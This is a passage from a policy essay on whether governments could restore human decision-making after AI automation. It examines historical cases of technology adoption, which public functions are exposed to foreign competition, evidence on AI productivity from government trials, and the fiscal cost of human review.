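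This is good evidence that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology, but it doesn't show that a single state has to keep up. Milner and Solstad try to explain worldwide waves of adoption, and they say they don't explain why some countries adopt faster than others. Concentration alone accounts for about 40 percent of the year-to-year variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. But when each observation is one technology in one country in one year, their model accounts for only 9 percent of the variation, even with all its controls. That leaves a lot of room for countries to differ from the worldwide pace. The study also doesn't track whether anyone punished late adopters.

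The study also covers physical equipment but not management practices, which are probably closer to how a benefits office reaches its decisions. In its formal model, consumers want the new technology and established firms resist it. When automation is reversed, voters are among those resisting. The model allows for this because it depends on the combined effort on each side. But a government that adopts railways against landowners' wishes takes a smaller electoral risk than one that restores machine decisions its voters have just rejected.

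The result may be mildly reassuring for smaller countries. If AI concentrates power further in the United States and China, and the historical pattern holds, other countries will face less pressure to adopt new technology. But part of the pattern may be that some countries adopt slowly because they can't get the technology. Milner and Solstad note that a few dominant states can more easily agree to keep it from others.

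### Japan and the gun

Japan is the most famous case of a country that seemed to turn away from a decisive technology. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers for the warlords fighting over the country. After the Tokugawa family unified Japan and became its military rulers, or shoguns, in 1603, the wars died down and guns became much less important. In the 1630s the government also cut most ties with Europe, leaving only the Dutch with a trading post at Nagasaki.

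In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan chose to go back to the sword, partly because guns let a farmer kill a trained samurai, and that the government did this by restricting who could make guns. He took this to show that a society could abandon a powerful weapon and still flourish.

Many historians think he exaggerated. The shogunate and the regional lords kept guns in their arsenals, and gunnery schools kept teaching. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell describes guns as a common tool in the countryside, where farmers used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. On this view, Japan kept its guns but stopped fighting wars, so its rulers had little reason to buy more or improve the ones they had.

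If Perrin was right, Japan's government deliberately gave up a military advantage and went unpunished for more than two centuries. If his critics are right, there was no real reversal, only a long period without competition. Both versions depend on Japan being an island country whose rulers had no strong enemy nearby. Spruyt remarks that a policy of isolation like Japan's was impossible for the states of Europe, which dealt and fought with one another constantly. A modern country is much more like those European states in this respect.

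In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open relations. He returned the next year with a larger squadron and obtained a treaty that opened two ports. Further treaties in 1858 limited the tariffs Japan could charge and exempted foreigners from its courts. The shogunate fell within ten years, and Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

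Even so, Japan was left exposed because it had missed two centuries of improvements made elsewhere, above all the beginning of industrialisation, and not because it had given up matchlocks. With a million well-kept matchlocks, it would have been almost as helpless against steam warships with heavy guns. A ban on AI throughout the economy would be a much closer parallel to Japan's case than a return to human officials in the pensions office.

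Japan overcame its long lag within about two generations. Its new rulers abolished the samurai domains, introduced conscription and imported foreign machinery and experts. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. It lost part of its sovereignty for half a century and its old government permanently, but it remained a state.

### How long laggards have had

Japan lagged for two centuries before a foreign power exploited its weakness, but the Soviet Union had far less time. In a 1931 speech that Milner and Solstad quote, Stalin said his country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. Germany invaded in 1941. Japan had longer mainly because it was surrounded by ocean and no powerful state wanted much from it until the 1850s, whereas the Soviet Union faced a hostile power with a large army. The size of each country's lag explains little of the difference.

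Foreign armed forces threatened both countries, which lagged dangerously in industry and modern weapons. Weak administration did harm more slowly, as when Hanseatic towns and their trading partners turned to territorial rulers over generations. Reversing automation only in civilian offices loosely resembles this slower case. AI could shorten the timescale, but no case here shows a state losing its independence because its officials decided ordinary claims more slowly than a neighbour's.

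Fear can change policy much faster than either kind of punishment. Sweden's parliament changed its mind about railways soon after a war broke out, although nobody had attacked Sweden. A government could likewise abandon an attempt to reverse AI automation because it expected to fall dangerously behind, whether or not the danger was real.

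## Which civilian functions face pressure from abroad

Fear of falling behind can make a government give up a reversal it could have afforded, so it matters which offices foreign competition can actually reach. Three questions help to identify them:

- Can the users leave? Founders and investors often can, while most patients, prisoners and pensioners can't.
- Does delay enter the price of traded goods or the return on an investment? An exporter pays for every day her goods wait at the border. A late pension can be a disaster for the pensioner, but it doesn't make the country's exports any dearer.
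- Can a rival's faster service draw business away? This requires a rival that wants the business. Governments compete for founders and factories, but hardly any of them compete for disability claimants, who would add to their spending.

The more of these answers are yes, the more exposed the function is.

### Moving to a better government

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout 1956) is the classic account of how people discipline governments by leaving them. Tiebout argued that people reveal which local services they want by moving. A family with children picks the suburb that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer picks the one with a municipal course. He was answering other economists, who had argued that no market could reveal how much people want public services because each person has a reason to understate the benefit and let others pay.

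His model assumes that residents move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. In the model, they all live on dividends, so they don't need to live near a job. It also assumes that no town's services affect its neighbours, and that every town has an ideal size that it tries to reach or keep. These assumptions fit countries much less well than suburbs, because emigrants face language barriers, immigration law and the loss of a job. Tiebout thought the argument applied "with less force" to American states, and he accepted the older view for federal spending.

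*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of informed movers can create competitive pressure that benefits everyone. If a few well-advised founders compare company registries, a registry has a reason to be quick for all founders. Disability pensions have no such minority, because almost nobody chooses a country by how quickly it processes claims.

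Companies are more mobile than households, and economists have measured how they respond to tax. De Mooij and Ederveen (2003), in *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment*, compared 25 studies and found a median increase in foreign direct investment of about 3.3 percent for each percentage point a country cuts from its tax rate. This estimate is for tax rates, so it doesn't measure how companies respond to a slower tax office. The effect of regulation is harder to estimate because a rule's burden can rarely be expressed as a single percentage.

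### What a day at the border costs

The best measurements of administrative delay come from trade. *Trading on Time*, by Djankov, Freund and Pham, used a 2005 survey of freight companies to measure how long it took to get a standard container from a factory in a country's largest city onto a ship. It took 5 days from Copenhagen and 116 from Bangui in the Central African Republic. Administrative hurdles such as customs, tax procedures and inspections caused about three quarters of the delay. An exporter in Burundi, for example, needed 29 signatures. Poor roads and ports caused the rest of the delay.

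The researchers compared similar countries selling to the same customer, such as Argentina and Uruguay selling to Brazil, to isolate the effect of delay. Each extra day before shipping reduced trade by more than 1 percent, and a 10 percent cut in delays raised exports by about 4 percent. Trade can also affect delay, since busy ports can afford better equipment, so the researchers ran a separate test on landlocked countries, using only the delays their goods met in neighbouring countries on the way to the sea.

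*Customs* (Volpe Martincus, Carballo and Graziano, 2015) uses something closer to an experiment. Uruguay's customs agency lets some export shipments through a green channel without checks and sends others to a red channel, where officials check the documents and the goods. Among shipments by the same firm of the same product to the same destination, the choice of channel is effectively random. Across all of the country's exports from 2002 to 2011, a 10 percent longer delay reduced a firm's exports by 3.8 percent, almost the same as the earlier estimate. Sales to newer buyers fell more, perhaps because those buyers couldn't tell whether a delay was due to a random inspection or an unreliable supplier.

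Other researchers express delay as an equivalent tariff. In *Time as a Trade Barrier*, Hummels and Schaur (2013) compared fast, expensive air freight with slow, cheap shipping and found that a day in transit is equivalent to a tariff of 0.6 to 2.1 percent, with parts and components the most sensitive to delay. *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2018) estimates that a day of border procedures is equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points and attributes the effect to the time spent preparing documents, which AI could shorten. In *Import Processing and Trade Costs*, Carballo, Graziano and colleagues (2025) estimate that import processing can cost as much as an 18 percent tariff, and that saving a day and a half would lower that to 13 percent.

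These effects are large, but they come from delays lasting days. If a country required an official to confirm every customs decision, and this added two hours, the delay would be equivalent to a tariff of between 0.05 and 0.18 percent, using Hummels and Schaur's range and assuming that the cost of delay is proportional to time. If the office closed for the weekend and a container waited 60 hours, the figure would be 1.5 to 5.3 percent. A government that wanted human customs decisions would therefore have good reason to pay for night and weekend shifts.

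Having officials review customs documents might not take many people. Uruguay's export transactions averaged at most 357 a day during the study period. At ten minutes each, the documents would take about 60 hours of work a day, which is roughly nine officials working seven hours each, plus some cover for nights. Physical inspections take longer, but customs would need people or machines to open the containers whether an official or an AI made the decision.

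### Companies that register abroad

Since the end of 2014, Estonia has allowed foreigners to set up and run Estonian companies online without living there. These e-residents started 5,556 companies in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024, according to e-Residency (2026), the state programme that serves them. They now start one in five new Estonian companies. The programme puts the state's direct revenue from e-residents and their companies at €124.9 million in 2025. Fees brought in €4.3 million of this, and the rest came from taxes, mostly on dividends and labour.

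So a good administrative service can attract outsiders, though the revenue figure overstates its appeal. Estonian World's *Estonia's e-residency posts record revenues* points out that much of the gain is concentrated and partly due to timing. Estonia had abolished a lower tax rate on regular dividends, and many companies brought payments forward to benefit from it. Biometric Update (2026) reported that only about 2,000 of the more than 39,000 companies founded by e-residents paid any tax in a recent year.

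Speed is only part of e-Residency's attraction. Liina Vahtras, who runs the programme, told ERR News that its biggest obstacle is the slow process around the plastic identity card. She expects a card-free version to increase company formation by at least 20 percent and bring in an extra €3 million to €9 million in tax a year. Even the higher figure is only about 7 percent of the 2025 revenue. Elsewhere she has credited the programme's success with start-ups partly to Estonia's tax system, which generally taxes profits only when a company pays them out.

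The founders' home countries lose less than you might expect from the number of companies, because a company run from Berlin usually still owes tax in Germany, wherever it is registered. Matching Estonia's speed also need not require automation. The 5,556 companies come to about 22 per working day, and if each registration took an official half an hour, two people could handle them.

Many large American firms incorporate in Delaware while operating elsewhere. Lawyers usually credit the state's Court of Chancery, where judges who specialise in company law decide cases without a jury. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In both cases, companies were responding to how judges decided cases rather than how quickly, so a jurisdiction that replaced its judges with software could conceivably lose business.

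### How exposed each function is

The evidence is strongest for customs and reasonably good for company registration. The ratings for visas, medicines, courts and policing are judgments about who can leave and whether other countries would want to attract them.

| Function | Can users leave? | Does delay affect prices or returns? | Can a rival draw business away? | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
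| Customs | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Buyers can switch to suppliers who deliver sooner |
| Company registration | Yes | Slightly | Yes | High | Founders can register abroad without moving |
| Industrial permits | Yes, before building | Yes | Yes | High | Investors can choose another site |
| Skilled-worker visas | Yes | Partly | Yes | Medium | Applicants have other offers, but pay and family often matter more than a few weeks |
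| Business taxation | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Medium | Tax rates probably matter more than the speed of an audit |
| Medicine approvals | Partly | Yes | Partly | Medium | Makers can launch elsewhere first, but still want a large market |
| Commercial courts | Yes | Partly | Yes | Medium | Contracts can name a foreign court, but companies also want good judges |
| Household building permits | No | Slightly | No | Low | The house has to stay where it is |
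| Criminal and family courts | No | No | No | Low | Parties can rarely choose another country's court |
| Pensions and disability benefits | No | No | No | Low | Claims depend on residence or past contributions, and rivals don't want the claimants |
| Policing | No | Slightly | No | Low | Residents can't get a burglary investigated abroad |

Industrial permits probably put the most money at risk. An investor who requires a return of 8 percent a year values a factory's income about 7 percent less if all of it arrives a year later. In Germany, reviews of large infrastructure projects sometimes take longer than the projects themselves, according to the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026). The German digital ministry has built a system that screens an application on the day it arrives, matches the facts to the relevant law and drafts a decision under human oversight.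 A government that reversed automation could keep such a system and still have officials decide every permit from the file, which could preserve much of the time saved.

Governments can also protect some of the medium-rated functions cheaply. Skilled-worker visas are a small part of most countries' casework, so a few extra officials could shorten the wait. Medicines regulators can rely on work done abroad. Since 2024, Britain's regulator has had a procedure for approving medicines based on decisions by trusted foreign regulators, so its own staff don't have to repeat the whole assessment.

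Policing might face pressure from abroad if weaker enforcement at home attracted criminals. Tiebout noted that a town suffers if its neighbour enforces the law badly. If automated police abroad caught money launderers much faster, some launderers might move their business to the country with human investigators. That country could limit the harm by letting AI search bank records while detectives decided whom to pursue.

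### Whether the contested functions are the exposed ones

A function can be easy to automate without being exposed to foreign competition. The World Economic Forum's report, written with the consulting firm Capgemini, scores 70 government functions on their readiness for AI agents. Experts rated each function from one to four on several criteria, which the report combines as follows:

readiness = potential − (implementation challenges + risk and ethical impact) / 2

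Potential is the average of three ratings: how far AI could automate the function, whether it needs agents, and its volume or importance. Implementation challenges cover data, technical integration and staff resistance. The risk score covers unfairness, privacy and the consequences of errors. A function scoring above 1.5 counts as highly ready, and one scoring from 1.0 to 1.5 as moderately ready. Only 10 functions reached the top group, another 25 needed further preparation, and 35 were in the low group, although the news site PYMNTS reported that half were ready for deployment now.

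| Function in the report | Potential | Challenges and risk, averaged | Readiness | Rank of 70 | Exposure abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit calculation and distribution | 3.33 | 1.83 | 1.50 | 12 | Low |
| Fraud detection and prevention | 3.67 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 13 | Mostly low |
| Licence issuance and suspension | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 18 | High for business licences |
| Revenue collection | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 28 | Medium for businesses |
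| Eligibility assessment | 3.00 | 3.17 | −0.17 | 61 | Low for benefits |
| Investigation and evidence | 2.67 | 3.17 | −0.50 | 66 | Low |

Calculating benefits is more ready for automation than issuing licences, but rivals can do much less to punish a country that leaves the calculation to people. The ranking also separates two parts of benefits work that voters might treat very differently. Software can work out the amount from fixed rules once someone has decided that a claimant qualifies, but deciding whether a claimant qualifies ranks near the bottom.

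That ranking fits poorly with the example that *Where should governments start with agentic AI?* (Ommundsen, 2026) uses to introduce the same framework. In this hypothetical case, someone applies for housing benefit at nine on a Sunday evening and is approved by Monday morning, after three agencies have assessed the claim without an employee logging in. This would depend on eligibility assessment, ranked 61st, and coordination between agencies, ranked 64th. The applicant would no doubt welcome the quick approval, but no foreign government would gain anything if it took a few days longer.

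The functions most likely to provoke a backlash seem to be among the least exposed. Of all 70 functions, eligibility assessment and investigation received the highest scores for risk and ethical impact, 3.67 each. These two functions cover much of what people fear from automated benefits and policing, namely losing an income or becoming a suspect because of a machine's mistake. The scores are expert opinion and don't measure public anger, but they reflect harms that voters could plausibly object to. High scores also lower a function's readiness rating by design, so contested functions can be expected to come out as poor candidates for automation.

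Fraud detection is probably the most useful case for a government considering a reversal. It ranks 13th for readiness, so many governments may automate it early, and false accusations of fraud could turn voters against AI. Putting investigators back in charge would not drive away trade or investment, at least for benefit claims.

Some government offices face both public demand for human officials and pressure from abroad. People living near a proposed chemical plant may insist on arguing with a human planner, and the investor may then build elsewhere. Immigration decisions are also politically contested, including those about engineers whom other countries want. Extra staff or AI drafting could reduce the delay, but any hearing that gives residents a real chance to stop the plant carries some risk of losing it.

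### The cost that reaches every function through taxes

One objection is that every function is exposed to pressure from abroad because taxes have to pay for it. A software company may never deal with the disability office, but its taxes help pay the office's staff, and the company can move abroad if human casework raises those taxes enough.

Tiebout illustrates this mechanism with lifeguards. If lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages, taxes rise in every town with a beach, and residents who don't care about the beach have to decide whether the tax saving would justify moving inland. Lifeguards have to work at the beach, but the cost of employing them can still drive residents away. The cost of human disability officers could likewise drive away people who never claim disability benefits.

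Governments may face this pressure even if nobody moves. Tiebout argues that a city manager who can't keep taxes low relative to similar towns will lose his job, because other towns' costs are public and easy to compare. A finance minister could face the same comparison if a neighbouring country halved its administrative budget.

The objection is sound, but companies that leave over taxes respond to their total tax bill, so a pound spent on disability officers puts no more pressure on the country than a pound spent on motorways. The government can keep the officers and save the money elsewhere, and it can also choose whom to tax. Raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point to pay for human casework would reduce foreign direct investment by about 3 percent, on De Mooij and Ederveen's median estimate. A land tax would put much less of the cost on anything that could move abroad.

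In Tiebout's model, towns don't all converge on the lowest tax. Some charge more and offer more, and they keep residents who want what they offer. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that is very critical of his paper, nevertheless calls it arguably the intellectual foundation of the case for tax competition. A country could likewise keep human officials if enough of its taxpayers valued them, though that becomes harder as its total bill for human administration grows relative to its rivals'.

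## How much AI saves in public offices

The more human administration costs compared with a rival's automated offices, the harder it is to defend, so a government that wants to reverse automation needs to know how much AI saves. Most of the published figures come from trials in 2024 and early 2025, when office staff tried assistants that draft and summarise text. The evaluators measured minutes saved, usually by asking the users.

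### Minutes a day from office assistants

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 British government employees used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, from 30 September to 31 December 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The trial had no comparison group, so these savings could not be checked against the time similar colleagues took to do the same work without Copilot.

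*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) surveyed 1,716 head-office staff who had a Copilot licence and 2,535 who didn't about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. Before the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes. The department suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on such tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. That may be right, but the estimate isn't very solid, because the adjustment nearly doubled it.

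The 19-minute figure is also easy to misread because it averages separate estimates for eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searches. Someone who did all eight every day would apparently save more than two and a half hours, which a manager would almost certainly notice. The survey answers are probably closer to impressions than to measurements.

The Department for Business and Trade used a stricter method, in which evaluators counted time as lost when someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was there. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 percent of them to volunteers, and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week, which about a third did. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), published by the department, reports small savings on most tasks, the largest of them on written work, but scheduling and image generation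 took longer than before. Slides took about seven minutes less to make but needed corrections, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. The six colleagues without a licence whom they interviewed hadn't noticed any improvement, but six is too few to rule one out.

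The highest estimate comes from Pennsylvania. State employees in its ChatGPT pilot used the tool for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes by doing so, according to exit surveys reported in Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has 'real promise'* (2025). But the participants were volunteers, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2025) acknowledges in *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* that they don't represent its workforce. About 175 people had access, and 136 gave feedback.

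British government programmers estimated a saving in between these, at 56 minutes a day. More than 1,000 of them, in 50 departments and agencies, had tried AI coding assistants, as Markson (2025) reported in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* shows that this figure also came from surveys. Australia tested Copilot across its government earlier, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) published its *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* while the British trial was still running.

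All these trials tested the mildest form of automation, in which AI drafts and an official decides. A reversal that kept the drafting tools would lose none of the time saved in these trials.

There is also some reason to doubt that users who feel more productive get more done. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Among those who used AI, 79 percent thought it made them more productive, but only 29 percent said it had raised what others expected of them. In the EU, 65 percent of respondents used generative AI, while 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. Many managers may not know that their staff use it. The respondents came from an online panel and are probably keener on technology than most officials.

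### Casework and output records

The best evidence on actual casework comes from Britain's asylum system. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had either of two AI tools with officials who had neither. One tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Officials logged 334 cases with it and 95 without it. Those who had the summaries got through the transcript 23 minutes (32 percent) faster, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool. The other tool finds information about conditions in the applicant's country and saved 37 minutes a case.

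An official with both tools might therefore save an hour per case, if the two savings add up. A sample of decisions showed no difference in quality between the groups. However, the 32 percent saving applies only to reading the transcript. Staff logged their own times, and the Home Office chose units by availability, not at random. Technical specialists also checked every summary in advance and withdrew the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, and the 23-minute saving doesn't account for their time.

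Records of output are better evidence than staff estimates. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) presents such records for two internal control offices in Brazil's Federal District, where staff learned to use free versions of commercial chatbots. In the health department's office, average processing time fell by 18 percent in 2024, from about 18 days. In the economic development department's office, average processing time halved in 2025, and staff wrote 85 percent more technical reports.

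Gomes managed both units and designed and taught the training. Neither office had a comparison group. The health office had also come through an unusually hard year, including a rush in August 2023 to process a batch of cases that were about to expire, so its times might have improved in a calmer year without AI.

At least one randomised trial has tested AI help for benefits staff. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food, reports that the trial found chatbots could help caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. But a caseworker who has to check whether an answer is accurate may save nothing.

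None of these tools finishes a case on its own, and there is much less evidence about agents that do. In Britain, an AI assistant for benefits caseworkers was still a proposal in May 2026, when it won £50,000 of technical support in a civil service competition (Horton, 2026, *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*). The Emirates publish figures for their agents, but these come from the bodies that run the agents.

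A government could test how much AI saves by running a randomised experiment like the one Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran for 17 days in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the experiment, which involved 647 customer-service workers. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on the chats that suited it and handled the rest themselves. A benefits agency could run a similar experiment with claims and follow them long enough to count the appeals.

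### The larger claims from Virginia and Washington

American officials have claimed much bigger savings than these trials found, though AI produced only part of those savings. Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management says in *ORM Achievements* that the state's regulatory improvements save it over $1.4 billion a year. WTOP's *Gov. Youngkin turns to AI to cut more red tape* (July 2025) reported that timelines at the state's environment department had dropped by 65 percent, and that new building rules had made a new house about $24,000 cheaper.

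But Virginia was only launching its AI review of regulations that month. The Office of the Governor of Virginia announced that the state had by then already passed its target of cutting regulation by 25 percent. In Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to 'supercharge' streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025), an official credited an online dashboard, where applicants can track their permit applications, with speeding up the process. The number of requirements cut or simplified has since risen from nearly 89,000 to over 119,000, and AI may deserve some credit for that increase. The earlier gains are more encouraging for a country considering a reversal, because they suggest that simpler rules and better tracking can shorten waits while people still make the decisions.

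The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the US federal government's buildings and much of its purchasing, aims to save a million hours of staff time by eliminating, improving or automating tasks, according to *GSA No. 2 talks 'million hours challenge,' scaling agency AI efforts* (Washington Technology, 2026). By June 2026 it claimed to have saved about 900,000 hours. *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* (FEDmanager) attributes only about 400,000 of those to automation with AI. The other 500,000 came from employees who pointed out processes the agency could improve. In August, the GSA's David Shive told reporters that getting organisations to change had often been a bigger challenge than the technology, according to Government Executive (2026).

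A million hours is about 500 full-time jobs for a year. Government Executive (2025) reported that at least 2,100 GSA employees accepted the administration's offer of deferred resignation in 2025, so even the full target would make up for less than a quarter of them. The agency's totals also don't show whether the remaining staff used AI to do the work of those who left or whether some of that work stopped. A later government that wanted human officials back would need to know this, because it would have to hire people for the work being done with AI's help, but perhaps not for the work that had stopped.

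### Why saved minutes may not become savings

A department spends less on staff only if it employs fewer people or avoids hiring more. In the Work and Pensions trial, 89 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. If 24 officials each save 19 minutes a day, the total equals one full-time job, but the department still cannot abolish any of the 24 jobs. The extra work may benefit the public, but it saves the finance ministry no money.

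Checking AI output uses up some of the time it saves. One official told the Department for Work and Pensions that, after verifying Copilot's results, they felt it would have been better to do the task by hand from the start. Errors that go unnoticed can take far more time to fix. If the Home Office had kept the faulty asylum summaries in use, which were 9 percent of the total, and one in three of them had caused a mistake that took officials 12 hours to correct on appeal, the corrections would have averaged about 22 minutes per case, nearly all of the 23 minutes saved. The one-in-three rate and the 12 hours are invented, but the example shows why a trial that measures time only up to the first decision can overstate the gain.

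Speeding up one step may also leave the applicant waiting just as long. The Brazilian health office had its rush in August 2023 because another part of the administration had held on to the files. An asylum seeker who waits months for an interview gains little if someone later reads the transcript 23 minutes faster.

In an office that is itself the bottleneck, though, small savings can shorten waits a lot. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from arrival to completion is

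W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the office can handle a week and λ is the number that arrive. If it can handle 100 and 95 arrive, the average case takes a fifth of a week, or one working day. If AI raises capacity to 110, the average falls to a third of a day. The same arithmetic is dangerous for a reversal. If a new human check cut capacity from 100 to 96, the average would rise from one working day to five. Hiring about 4 percent more staff would prevent that, so a government restoring human decisions should hire before the rule takes effect.

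Public offices may need some of the capacity AI saves to handle extra demand, because the public uses AI too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Some German social courts, for instance, attribute much of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The paper makes no causal claims, and it includes only cases where somebody had already blamed AI.

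This pressure will also reach countries that keep human officials, and it will probably hurt them more. When a complaint grows from two pages to ten, a person takes longer to read it, but the cost of processing it with software barely rises. Governments can limit demand by charging fees or capping the number of requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work quickly but warn that they often make public services less accessible.

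Productivity in Britain's public services grew by only 0.2 percent a year between 1997 and 2019, despite two decades of digital programmes, according to official statistics cited by Esnaashari and colleagues. AI may do better, but ministers are already making spending decisions on the assumption that it will. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has called for more robust evidence for claims about AI and public sector productivity (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

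### What human review costs per case

A human-decision requirement can cost very little if it only obliges officials to check a result. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one American state where experienced caseworkers took less than 5 minutes to check the income recorded in a food-assistance case before payment. A broader check took about 7.5 minutes. At the $40 an hour Chohlas-Wood assumes for wages and benefits, the income check costs at most $3.33 and the broader one about $5.

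An official could do 56 of the broader checks in seven hours. This allows a more meaningful review than confirming 1,000 outcomes a day, and it is still affordable. At $5 a check, a country that made 20 million benefit decisions a year would pay $100 million to check them all, or about 0.003 percent of a $3 trillion economy. This excludes the time caseworkers need to correct the errors that reviewers find, and the cost of appeals. But reviews also prevent appeals. If an appeal cost $500, the checks would pay for themselves by preventing one appeal for every 100 cases.

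Having an official reach her own decision from the file costs much more. Reading an asylum transcript without AI takes about 72 minutes, which costs $48 at the same hourly rate, and the reading is only one step in the decision.

Mistakes can also cost a government more than employing people to catch them. From October 2027, American states that make errors in 6 percent or more of their SNAP payments, by value, will have to pay at least 5 percent of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. Chohlas-Wood simulated how states might avoid this by having experienced staff check cases before payment. In one version, a statistical model picks out risky cases and staff search them for errors. In another, AI reads the documents and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. A third combines the two.

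Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the threshold, the combined version brought 26 below it. Statistical risk scores alone brought 25 below it, at a median of about seven times the cost. AI flags alone, which can't reveal a job the applicant never mentioned, brought only 19 below it. In nearly every case, the reviews cost much less than the smallest penalty.

These results depend on a hypothetical AI system that Chohlas-Wood did not test. The simulation assumes that the system catches 80 percent of the errors visible in the documents and that 80 percent of its flags are correct. It also assumes that checking a flag takes half as long as searching part of a case and is more likely to fix the problem. Much of the sevenfold advantage follows from these assumptions, although the combined version stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied them.

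The order of the work matters more for a reversal than the exact numbers. In this design, a caseworker decides first and AI then checks the decision for mistakes, so a country could return every decision to officials and still use AI to make those decisions more accurate.

### The fiscal penalty

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more a country would spend on administration than an automated rival. Let p be administrative pay as a share of GDP, a the share of that work which AI can do, and s the saving on that work after paying for the software and for any people who supervise it:

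fiscal penalty = p × a × s

If p is 3 percent, a is 50 percent and s is 30 percent, the penalty is 0.45 percent of GDP. The 50 percent is a guess. The 30 percent is close to what the Home Office measured for reading asylum transcripts, but it may be too high for whole cases.

The 3 percent is also an assumption, and probably high for central government alone. Britain's civil service has roughly half a million staff. If each costs £55,000 a year including pension contributions, the total is £27.5 billion, or a little under 1 percent of a GDP of about £3 trillion. This total excludes administrators in local councils and the health service but includes prison officers and others whose work AI can't easily take over. The penalty is therefore worth calculating for both 1 and 3 percent.

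| Case | Share of work AI does | Saving on that work | Penalty if pay is 1% of GDP | Penalty if pay is 3% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: assistants save a few minutes a day | 100% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Middle: AI does half the work | 50% | 30% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| High: agents do most casework | 80% | 90% | 0.72% | 2.16% |

The low case uses the British office trials, where the savings of 19 to 26 minutes are about 4 to 6 percent of a working day. It optimistically assumes that the government could turn all of those minutes into lower spending. In the high case, agents do four fifths of the work at a tenth of the present cost. None of the trials described above comes close to testing that, but someone who expects competition to defeat a reversal should have roughly this future in mind.

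In an economy of £3 trillion, 0.45 percent is £13.5 billion a year. Britain would have to add nearly 2 pence to the basic rate of income tax to raise that much. Voters might well refuse, though a government elected to restore human officials could at least ask them. The upper figure in the high case is £65 billion, close to Britain's defence budget, and would be much harder to sustain. In either case, the cost would not compound over time.

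Most reversals would cost less than the table suggests, because a country can keep its AI assistants. If its officials decided every claim with AI help while its rivals reached the high case, it would lose the difference between the high and low cases, which is about 2 percent of GDP with the larger payroll and 0.7 percent with the smaller. It could reduce the loss further by restoring human decisions only where voters care about them.

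Other costs could make the penalty larger or smaller. If AI-written claims increased the work of human offices by half, every figure in the table would rise by half. Accuracy also matters, because many countries spend far more on benefits than on administering them. If a country pays out 10 percent of GDP in benefits and its officials overpay by one percentage point more than a rival's AI does, the reversal costs another 0.1 percent of GDP. If the AI overpays by one point more than the officials, the reversal saves that amount.

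Reversing automation costs a government more once it has let its caseworkers go, because it has to fund their salaries again and may also have to pay for the AI contracts for a while. If it reverses course while they are still on the payroll, it gives up a saving it hasn't yet made, so its spending need not rise.

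## What slow administration has cost rich countries

The fiscal penalty covers only what a government spends on its own offices. Slow offices also harm the people who wait for them, such as a founder who can't trade until her company is registered. Rich countries that moved their paperwork online much later than others give some idea of how large these losses can be. In one respect the comparison exaggerates the losses from taking decisions back from AI, because a country that did so could keep the online forms and shared databases that the late movers lacked.

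### Germany's missed deadline

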